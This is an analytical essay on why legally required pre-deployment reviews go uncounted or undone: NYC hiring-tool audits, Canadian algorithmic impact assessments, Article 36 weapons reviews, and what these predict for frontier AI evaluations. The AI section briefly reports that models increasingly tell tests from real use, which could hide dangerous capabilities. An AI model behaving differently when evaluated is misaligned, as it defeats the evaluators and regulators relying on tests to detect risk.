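# Why legally required pre-deployment reviews go undone, and what that predicts for AI evaluations

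## Reviews required before deployment, and how a missing one is counted

A pre-deployment review is an assessment or registration that the law requires before a product, project, weapon or trial goes ahead. Such laws cover dams, drug trials, missiles and, more recently, software, but many of the reviews they require are never found. For example, since July 2023 New York City has required employers that screen job applicants with certain automated tools to commission a bias audit every year and post the results online. That autumn, 155 student investigators searched for the audits of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, reports that the students and the researchers running the project found 18.

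The researchers warn against treating 18 out of 391, or about 5%, as the share of employers who obeyed the law, because nobody outside a firm can tell whether it uses a tool that the law covers. Anyone measuring how often required reviews go undone faces some version of this problem, so it helps to establish first exactly what a law requires, and from whom.

### What the law asks for

The word "review" covers several different duties. A duty to assess requires someone to find something out, such as whether a weapon would be lawful to use. A duty to disclose requires them to show a regulator or the public what they found or what they plan. A duty to obtain approval requires them to wait until an authority agrees. A statute may impose one of these duties alone or combine them.

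The duty to assess is most limited in weapons law. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This wording, which Buchan (2026) sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, does not require the state to tell anyone what it determined.

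New York's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, requires employers to engage an independent auditor, post a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance* described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, so they had completed the assessment but broken the duty to disclose it.

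Environmental law often goes further and requires approval. In India a developer needs environmental clearance before construction begins. On 29 July 2026 the country's Supreme Court held that prior clearance remains the rule but allowed the government to create a narrow, time-limited scheme for exceptional cases, according to the judgment summary in Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III*.

Approval creates a gate, where someone else withholds something the party needs until the review exists. A ministry can hold back a permit, and a regulator can keep a product off the market. Gates also exist outside government, as when a journal refuses to publish an unregistered trial. Article 36 has no gate in this sense, because the state that owes the review is also the one that wants the weapon, and no outsider holds anything back. Buchan does credit it with a "gatekeeping role", and a state's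 own lawyers may well stop a purchase.

### Four regimes, and who owes the review in each

States have a legal duty to review weapons. A member of a standing committee, a defence official or, according to Buchan, even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser can carry out the review, but if it is missing, the state is in breach. The International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2016), reported that 15 to 20 states were known to conduct their own reviews, at a time when the treaty had 174 parties.

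An environmental impact assessment is a study, which a project's developer must provide, of how the project, such as a mine or a motorway, would affect its surroundings. *Assessing Environmental Impacts*, the United Nations Environment Programme's survey of national laws, divides the process into steps. The first is screening, which determines whether the project needs an assessment. The later steps are scoping and impact analysis, a review of the resulting report, the decision, and follow-up, with public participation throughout.

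The sponsor of a clinical trial, typically a drug company, university or hospital, has to register it by entering the plan in a public database before the trial starts, so that readers can later compare the published results with what the researchers set out to measure. *RegCheck* (2026), a paper on software for making such comparisons, notes that registration is a legal requirement in the United States and Europe, among other places. The sponsor doesn't have to test anything in order to register.

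In hiring, the duty falls on the employer that uses the tool. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, which built the model and holds the data an auditor would want. The New York law places no duty on the vendor.

### Four ways to fail

The responsible party may never do the review, may do it late, when the project is already under way or the product is on sale, or may do it and hide it. It may also practice "paper compliance", producing a document that meets the formal requirement but could not have changed the decision.

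Outsiders have trouble telling missing, hidden, late and hollow reviews from one another and from proper ones. They find nothing published whether an audit was hidden or never happened. A late review looks punctual to anyone who checks after it has arrived and ignores the date, and a hollow report is archived with the thorough ones. A count of visible documents can therefore be too low or too high, since it leaves out hidden reviews and includes late and empty ones.

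Whether a review is late also depends on when the law requires it to begin. ICRC guidance to states applies Article 36 from the first research stage, when a weapon is still a concept. A state that first reviews a missile when it is finished and ready for delivery is therefore late, even though the review comes before deployment.

Paper compliance takes the most work to detect, because somebody has to read the document and compare it with what happened. In clinical trials, a registered plan guards against researchers choosing their analysis after seeing the data, but only if someone checks the published paper against the plan. *RegCheck* treats the labour of checking as a serious obstacle to making registration work in practice. A sponsor could register a plan on time and then depart from it freely, and a count of registrations would miss the departure.

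### The denominator problem

The performance rate is the share of legally required reviews that the responsible parties actually did, on time unless stated otherwise:

performance rate = reviews done ÷ reviews required

The denominator is the number of cases in which the law required a review. Without it, even a careful count of the reviews is not enough to calculate a rate.

Suppose a city has 400 firms, and the law requires every firm that uses a certain kind of machine to carry out a safety review. An investigator checks all 400 websites and finds 20 reviews. She does not know which firms have the machine, so she cannot tell how many of the firms without a posted review were required to do one.

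| Firms the law covers | Reviews found | Performance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% |

Her evidence is the same in every row. It fits a law that almost everyone ignores and a law that everyone obeys.

The table also assumes that no firm has completed a review without publishing it. If 100 firms fall under the law and 20 post reviews, but others keep theirs private, 20% is only a minimum, and the true rate could be anything up to 100%. (If the law required publication, the private reviews would count as failures and the rate would stay at 20%, so a performance rate means little unless readers know which duty it measures.) The table further assumes that every firm that posted a review had to do one, but cautious firms sometimes comply with laws that do not apply to them. If five of the 20 did so, only 15 of the 100 covered firms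 have posted a review, and the minimum drops to 15%. *Null Compliance* raises both possibilities for New York and declines to say what percentage of employers complied.

For weapons reviews, the list of treaty parties is public, so one can count the states that should be doing reviews, but not the reviews they should have done. Article 36 requires a review of each new weapon, and a state with a review procedure could review a rifle and skip a drone. Even the fraction of states that do reviews is hard to calculate correctly. The ICRC includes the United States among the countries that review their weapons, but the United States is not a party to the protocol and, as Buchan notes, reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Dividing the ICRC's count by the number of treaty parties would therefore include a country in the numerator that is not in the denominator.

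Environmental law partly solves this problem through screening, the step that decides which projects need an assessment. One country's regulation, as summarised in ELAW's *EIA Procedure*, lists the types of project that need one and lets the ministry add others that may significantly affect the environment. When an official records that decision, outsiders can count the cases, but they will still miss projects whose developers start work without asking for a decision.

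### What the choice of cases does to the answer

These four regimes are worth comparing because each requires a review before the event, and because somebody has tried to count the reviews or gone to court over a missing one. They are not a random sample, since researchers are more likely to study a duty when they suspect that people ignore it. An average across the four would probably understate how often people do legally required reviews in general.

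This affects comparisons between the regimes less, since all four attracted attention. If parties perform better where someone can withhold a permit than where nobody can, a bad reputation does not explain the difference, because both regimes have one. But with only four regimes, which differ in many ways at once, such a comparison can only suggest a cause.

Other choices of cases would make required reviews look more reliable. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on eight fields, including civil aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, where decades of regulatory infrastructure support strict testing before deployment. Those regimes often arose in response to well-documented failures. Required testing reliably happens for aircraft, but that is weak evidence that it will happen under a young law with a small enforcement office.

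Microsoft, itself an AI developer, concludes that no analogy fits AI perfectly, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives two reasons. AI capabilities change quickly, which makes them hard to audit before deployment. Experts also disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. Both reasons affect the quality of a review more than whether a company does one at all, and the older regimes are most useful for understanding whether reviews get done.

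### Frontier models and model evaluations

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. General-purpose models can handle many kinds of task, including writing prose and computer code, analysing images and operating other software. Frontier models are the most capable of these, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

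Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually go by the computing power used to train a model. California's *SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union's threshold for its stricter duties is a tenth of that, 10²⁵ (DLA Piper, 2025). Computing power is only a rough measure of capability, and it may be becoming less accurate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains had come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. California's total includes the refinements but not the computing done when the model is used.

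A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that bears on its risks. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make the model behave in ways the developer does not want. An uplift study measures how much the model helps people with a task. Like a medical trial, it compares the results of participants who use the model with those of participants who have, for example, only an internet connection.

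The distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do matters for the law, because a developer could test one and neglect the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

Evaluations do sometimes change decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected. An AI developer may therefore test conscientiously and still learn less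 than the law assumes.

These weaknesses contributed to a debate over whether governments should require evaluations at all. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, presents views on both sides. Opponents pointed to the lack of agreed standards and the cost for small businesses, and some commenters wanted companies to assess themselves instead of hiring auditors. The agency favoured requiring independent evaluations where warranted, as a check on false claims and risky systems.

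Where a law does require evaluations, it is again hard to know how many should have been done. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used in training, so the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it from hardware or data. When it can't, it uses benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list from around mid-2025 has 33 models at or above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, plus 22 that are probably below it but might not be. Suppose a law applied to all 55 models and required an evaluation of any above the threshold, and an outsider found evaluations for 30 of the 33. The performance rate would be 91% if the 22 doubtful models were all below the threshold, and could be as low as 55% if they were all above it.

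## Who decides whether a review is required: hiring-algorithm audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law requires an audit of its hiring algorithm. This is self-scoping, in which the party under a duty judges whether the duty applies to it. Self-scoping is common and often harmless. A restaurant owner can't pretend for long that he needs no alcohol licence, because his customers can see that he serves alcohol. In hiring, however, the duty depends on how much weight the employer gives to a computer's score, which nobody outside the firm can see.

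### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a "simplified output" about a person, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview them. It applies only if an employer uses the software to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion when screening applicants or choosing whom to promote. The duty to commission an audit also begins only once someone has applied for a specific job. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in a set of answers titled *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an employer does not need an audit to use software to search a bank of CVs or to decide whom to invite to apply.

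The bias audit must be no more than a year old when the employer uses the tool. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with low ratios, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

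Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it will start using the tool. The city keeps no central collection of these summaries. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the jobs page is enough. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability.

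An employer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and so does a missing notice. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum for an employer that never complies at $547,500 a year.

### How an employer can conclude that it is exempt

In most cases, whether an audit is required depends on the words "substantially assist", because in 2023 researchers knew of no hiring tool on the market that fully replaced human judgment. The department's final rule defines the phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

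Suppose two firms lease the same tool, which scores applicants from 0 to 100 and would give a person the same score at either firm. One firm bases 60% of its decision on the score and 40% on a recruiter's reading of the CV. Because the score counts for more than the recruiter's opinion, the firm must have the tool audited for bias. The other firm weights the two equally, so it needs no audit as long as the score never overrules the recruiter's opinion.

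Few outsiders could tell if the second firm lied about the weights. It might not even need to lie, since a recruiter who never assigns percentages may not know how much a score has influenced her. With the computing thresholds in AI laws, someone who had the data could at least check the number.

The definition also has a technical loophole, because it covers only tools in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that this excludes a formula whose weights people set by hand, even if they chose those weights in order to discriminate.

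Groves and colleagues, some of whom had submitted comments themselves, analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Vendors lobbied for narrower definitions, and industry commenters wanted to keep the test. The department kept it, but had limited room to do otherwise because the phrase came from the statute that the city council had passed.

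There are reasons for the design. *Null Compliance* notes that regulators commonly let firms work out whether a rule applies to them, and that the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. An employer that escapes the law by relying less on its software may also have done roughly what the law's supporters wanted. But an employer can claim to rely less on its software without changing anything.

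### What the missing audits mean

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators from a large Cornell University class searched for employers' disclosures in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. After an hour's training, they spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a determined job seeker might. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask what the searches had missed.

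Besides the 18 audit reports, the searches found 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Many of the 391 employers had no open jobs in New York at the time, but excluding them barely changes the result. Of the 267 with open jobs there, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The sample came mostly from firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, who tend to go into professional jobs, so it was not typical of the city's employers. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, which would have raised the number of audits.

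The researchers describe the other 373 employers as cases of null compliance, meaning no review is visible and outsiders cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or the law did not apply. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons why no review was found, ranging from innocent to plainly unlawful under the wording of the law.

| Why investigators might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
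|---|---|
| It does not use a hiring tool of this kind | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is exempt | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not by doing so |
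| It posted the material somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the posting must be conspicuous |

Many employers seem to think the law does not apply to them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said so. Those 23 may include both firms that used no hiring algorithm and firms that used one but judged it exempt, and firms with something to hide were presumably less likely to answer. One employer replied that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, which meant it complied with the law without needing an audit.

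Other employers seemed to hedge on whether the law covered them. One posted an audit below a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. Several told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that is the most heavily weighted criterion.

Outsiders may be able to conclude little even when they have an audit in hand, as another case shows. An employer posted an audit with some impact ratios below 0.8, the level below which US regulators begin to suspect discrimination, then removed it before the study began. The employer may have been hiding an embarrassing result, or it may have stopped using the tool in New York and so no longer needed an audit. It did not respond to the researchers' inquiry.

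Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who had worked with the New York law. Most of the auditors approved of its aims but thought it a poor way to achieve them. One participant complained that the definition of a covered tool "creates huge loopholes", and another described clients who began by asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. Groves and colleagues concluded that the definition became so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. Interviewees who knew how the law had been drafted blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers.

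Employers that accepted that they had to commission an audit often needed help from vendors, which had no duty under the law. Auditors need data on how a tool has treated applicants, but interviewees described vendors who were reluctant to release it or had signed non-disclosure agreements that got in the way. One auditor called vendor cooperation one of the biggest obstacles to complying. An employer whose case is borderline can avoid both the auditor's fee and a dispute with its vendor by deciding that the law does not apply.

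These auditors have a stake in a broader law because it would bring them more customers. They also mostly met employers that had at least considered an audit, so their accounts are good evidence of why clients hesitated but can't show how many employers never called an auditor.

### Enforcement that waits for complaints

Inspections could distinguish employers that are exempt from those that only claim to be, but New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints. It asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received, and an explanation of the suspected violation.

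An applicant would normally learn about the tool from the notice. If the employer skips both the audit and the notice, she sees an ordinary rejection and has nothing to report, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint. Even if she guesses that software ranked her CV, she cannot know whether the ranking outweighed everything else, so she cannot tell whether the law applied. One practitioner in *Auditing Work* thought the burden of proof made a successful complaint impossible. *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, identified no complaints.

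In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had tested the complaints system by phoning 311, the city's public helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, two consultants who advise employers, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it concerned.

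The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. No tribunal has ruled on these 17, and a single company may account for several of them. The Comptroller's auditors attributed the gap to the department not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office, which had offered expertise.

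The choice of companies is more informative about self-scoping than the errors are. Timko and Schmidt note that the 32 came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified them as having posted audits. The department therefore checked employers that had accepted the duty, and the list would not have included an employer that had wrongly declared itself exempt and posted nothing.

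The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. But few complaints could mean either that employers obeyed the law or that applicants didn't know there was anything to complain about. The Comptroller found that the department had never investigated which explanation was correct.

It is also unclear how much the department could do on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it. The statute lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct any violation without waiting for a complaint, but it contains no express power to demand an employer's records. The Comptroller therefore seems right that the department is allowed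 to look for violators, but the department might struggle to prove the violations it suspected.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, the use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools, and closer reviews of posted audits, including whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the auditors had identified. The promised changes should help with employers that have posted an audit or drawn a complaint, but they do little to increase the risk of enforcement for employers that have done neither.

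The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a further study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including those used in employment decisions, affect employees.

### When government agencies judge themselves

Private employers have commercial reasons to read a law narrowly, but governments also leave their agencies to report on themselves. In another review, the State Comptroller's office examined New York City's own use of AI and found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, and that some risk assessments were voluntary (City & State, August 2026).

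Canada makes a better comparison, because people have counted both the federal government's AI systems and its published reviews. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks, and publish the results before using the system. The duty applies when a system makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

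This definition is much harder to escape than New York's. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers a system that gives an official a score or a summary during the decision, even if the official has the final word. Software that filters CVs for government jobs counts, no matter how much weight the recruiter gives it. *Null Compliance* recommends a similar change in New York, so that the law would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. An earlier internal review of Canada's directive found that it left out hiring and promotions at the time, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*.

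Departments still make the first judgment about whether the directive applies. According to the guide, they should consult their own lawyers if they are unsure whether a decision is administrative. A team at the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the directive, also offers advice.

Published assessments were scarce from the start. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board itself. By April 2024 there were 18. That month, a Canadian Press story carried by the radio station CJME compared those 18 with a register of 303 automated tools that Joanna Redden of Western University had spent two years compiling from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests.

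Federal agencies used about 288 of the tools in Redden's register, or 95%. Eighteen assessments for 288 tools is roughly 6%, which is close to the 5% of employers with posted audits in New York and just as hard to interpret. The Treasury Board's explanation was that many government uses of AI have no direct impact on individuals or businesses. Some of Redden's examples fit this explanation, such as a tool for tracking invasive plants and another for spotting marine mammals in aerial images. Her register also includes software that the Canada Revenue Agency uses to predict court rulings, and the guide lists that agency as outside the directive. Systems that predate April 2020 are also exempt until a department significantly modifies them.

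But the register also includes tools that sort visa applications, which clearly affect individuals. Some of those tools may be among the 18 with published assessments. We cannot tell from the two totals alone how many tools needed an assessment and never got one.

Even Canada's register of government AI systems does not show how many systems require a review. In August 2025, Global News quoted a Treasury Board official acknowledging that there was no "full and complete list" of the government's AI uses. The government released its first register that November, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 institutions. New York has nothing comparable for private employers. But 409 is the wrong denominator for calculating the share of required reviews that were done. According to *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal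 government* (Government of Canada, 2025), the register includes early research projects, which the directive exempts. It may also omit some simple rule-based systems that the directive covers.

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use, but one cannot simply subtract those either. A tool that only officials use may help them decide whether a member of the public gets a benefit or a colleague gets a job. The register fields that Das and colleagues describe include each system's users, developer and data sources, but not whether the department believes the directive applies.

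In autumn 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed that, before a system goes into use, a senior official in the department sign a report confirming that it complies. The Secretariat would then publish a yearly summary. The proposal would make a named person answerable for every system that a department accepts as covered, but it would not reveal how many systems departments had wrongly judged exempt, because nobody would have to sign a report for those.

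## Who can see whether a review was done: legal reviews of new weapons

Reviews of new weapons are hard to count because outsiders have no right to see them. A state does not have to disclose that it conducts reviews, and no international body checks whether it does. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision that creates the duty, made this point to diplomats in 2016. The difficulty is different with New York's law on hiring software, because employers there can argue that the law does not cover their software, which a defence ministry buying a missile can hardly do.

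### What a state has to determine

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check the legality of new weapons, means of warfare and methods of warfare. A means of warfare is equipment that contributes directly to attacks without being a weapon itself, such as a surveillance system that officers use to choose targets. A method is a way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing.

The duty lasts until a weapon enters service, and it covers weapons bought off the shelf. Under the ICRC's 2006 guidance, a weapon is "new" if a state is acquiring it for the first time, however old the design, or has modified it in a way that alters its function. A state should also re-examine weapons it already owns when it joins a treaty that may affect them.

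*Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) divides the legal test into three steps. The reviewer first asks whether a treaty or customary international law already bans or restricts the weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. If no specific rule applies, the reviewer turns to general rules, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, or that are likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. If those rules don't settle the matter, the reviewer considers the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can be unlawful on that ground alone.

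The reviewer judges the weapon by its normal or expected use, because soldiers could misuse almost any weapon. Many weapons are lawful in one setting but not in another. A bomb with a very wide blast might be acceptable at sea but not in a town, so a reviewer might approve it on conditions that the armed forces then write into their operating rules. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey of nine countries' procedures for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that almost every Dutch review up to 2017 ended with conditions of some kind.

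### How Britain reviews a weapon

The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. Britain's is among the best documented because the Ministry of Defence described it in *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). The reviewers are military lawyers from the navy, army and air force. They work at a defence think tank outside the command of all three services, so they do not answer to the service that wants the weapon.

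Suppose the British army wants a new guided missile. Lawyers review it three times: when the ministry decides to spend money on developing the capability, when it commits to buying a particular missile, and when the finished missile enters service. One lawyer follows the project throughout. The team buying the missile must hand over all relevant documents as they become available, including the results of live firing and computer modelling, and the lawyer lists them in the review's footnotes to show readers what the conclusions rest on.

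The lawyer then sends a draft to the buying team, which checks that the lawyer has understood the technology. A second lawyer reviews the advice, and both lawyers sign it. The advice may limit how the army can use the missile, and any later change in its use or capability leads to another review. In an emergency, the lawyers can give advice orally and write it up afterwards.

The lawyers also write "non-reviews". If they decide that equipment such as a new radio falls outside Article 36, they record that decision for the buying team and the government's files. Neither New York's employers nor Canada's departments have to do this when they decide that a law on algorithms does not apply to them. With a complete file of reviews and non-reviews, an auditor could check whether the lawyers had correctly decided which equipment needed a review. But the file stays inside government, and the ministry's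 account gives no figures for either reviews or non-reviews.

When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the new rules would not apply to nuclear weapons, so its lawyers do not review them.

### Counting procedures instead of reviews

Nobody has published figures on what share of required weapons reviews are carried out. Researchers have instead counted the states known to have a review procedure, which is much easier to find out.

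In 2006 the ICRC reported that nine states had confirmed having a review procedure, when the protocol had about 166 parties. By 2016 the ICRC put the number at 15 to 20, and the protocol had 174 parties. Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, a book from the early 2020s, has the most detailed count since then and identifies at least 20 states. All three totals include the United States, and Jevglevskaja's also includes Israel. Neither country is a party to the protocol, so the share of parties known to have a procedure excludes them.

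| Date of count | States with a known procedure | Of which parties | All parties | Share of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9 | 8 | 166 | 5% |
| 2016 | 15 to 20 | 14 to 19 | 174 | 8% to 11% |
| Early 2020s | At least 20 | At least 18 | 174 | At least 10% |

Other estimates are vaguer. In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 put the number of states at fewer than 30, and in 2026 Buchan still relied on a 2019 article that put it below 20.

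The apparent doubling since 2006 is partly due to researchers knowing more. Argentina and Denmark told other governments in 2005 that they respected Article 36, but neither was on the ICRC's list the following year. Some of the rise is real, since Switzerland made reviews a formal requirement in 2007 and had not conducted them systematically before.

The evidence also varies by state. Jevglevskaja interviewed the reviewing authorities in Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. She lists Russia, Italy and Finland because their diplomats said at arms control meetings that their countries complied. She remarks that speakers at those meetings praise weapons reviews so often that a newcomer might think most of the states present conduct them.

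These counts could be too low, because a state may review its weapons without telling anyone. Still, Jevglevskaja thinks it reasonable to assume that most states have no procedure, and several governments' open scepticism about reviews supports that assumption. The counts could also make the listed states look better than they are, because a ministry with an excellent procedure may fail to use it. Most of the procedures that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe depend on somebody inside the armed forces or the ministry telling the reviewers about a weapon, so the reviewers may never learn of one that nobody reports. In Belgium, the head of each weapons programme must tell them, and in the Netherlands, a review starts when one of the services asks for it.

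It is also unclear whether lacking a procedure is itself a breach. The ICRC holds, and repeats in a 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, that every party must at least have a permanent procedure that is mandatory for all weapons purchases and development. If the ICRC is right, roughly nine in ten parties are not known to have met even this first requirement. Under Buchan's looser reading of the article, a small state that buys a new rifle once a decade could comply without a permanent procedure, and counts of states with such procedures would not include it.

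Sweden comes closest to having the figures needed to calculate what share of required reviews are done. Its reviewing body told Boulanin and Verbruggen that it conducted two or three reviews a year, and Swedish agencies must report all their weapons projects to it. An auditor with lists of the reported projects and the reviews could check which projects had been reviewed, but would miss any that the agencies had failed to report.

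### Secrecy and the lack of an overseer

Governments have good reasons to keep the content of a review secret, because it may reveal how accurate a weapon is or where it fails, and because it includes manufacturers' technical data. But states with similar concerns differ in how much they let people see, as six countries in Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey illustrate.

| State | Who could see the record of a review in 2017 |
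|---|---|
| Belgium | Officials who need to know, although the records are not classified |
| Germany | Decided case by case under national law |
| Netherlands | Government employees who need to know |
| New Zealand | Officials, and possibly members of the public who request official information |
| Sweden | Anyone who requests it, unless the document is classified |
| United States | Generally the office that wrote it, since the records are classified |

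A state could say how many missiles its lawyers reviewed last year without revealing any missile's range. Denmark published its regulation on weapons reviews in 2018, and the ICRC asks states to share their procedures but not necessarily their conclusions. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapons wrote that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability," Computer Weekly reported. The committee noted that parliaments have established ways of handling sensitive information.

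Secrecy explains why outsiders cannot count reviews, but not why a state would fail to do them. The lack of any overseer is a more likely reason. A government that skips a review risks no inspection or fine, and probably no embarrassment. The protocol entitles its parties to ask one another about their procedures, but a state that asks can learn that a procedure exists without learning whether anyone uses it.

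However, the lack of oversight is the same for every party. It may help explain why so few states are known to conduct reviews, but some other factor must explain why New Zealand does and most others apparently do not.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether reviews do any good. The campaign group Article 36 found little evidence that they had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service, but such evidence might be missing even if reviews work. In the Netherlands, reviewers tell the service early if they are going to reject a weapon, so that it can withdraw its request or propose a different weapon. The service can therefore drop an unlawful weapon without a formal rejection, and outsiders can't tell whether reviewers block weapons or approve everything.

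### Lawyers, suppliers and the meaning of "new"

Scholars have long disagreed over whether states break treaties because they cannot comply or because nobody makes them. A shortage of expertise is a plausible reason that states fail to review new weapons. A reviewer needs to know all the international law that binds the state, not only the law of war, and must understand test results, ballistics and medical evidence well enough to question the experts. Many small defence ministries may employ nobody with this knowledge. The ICRC runs training workshops for states that have no review procedure yet.

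But an ordinary review need not be a large task. Britain assigns one lead lawyer to a weapon and a second to check the work. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, knew of no backlog or delay that the American process had caused, according to *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point. But Parks had helped to run that system, and it served the world's richest armed forces. New Zealand is stronger evidence, because it has a small military and still forbids its forces to bring a weapon into service until the director of defence legal services has found it lawful.

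Many states import their weapons and may see no reason to repeat the seller's work. The ICRC said in 2016 that many states without their own reviews relied on manufacturers' information and on other countries' reviews. This probably explains much of the gap. Relying on an exporting state's review is also legally risky, because that state tests the weapon against its own obligations, which may differ from the buyer's. In 2017, for example, the US Department of Defense regarded cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, as legitimate weapons. New Zealand has joined the 2008 treaty that bans them. If it had relied on an American review of such a weapon, it could have bought something its own law prohibits.

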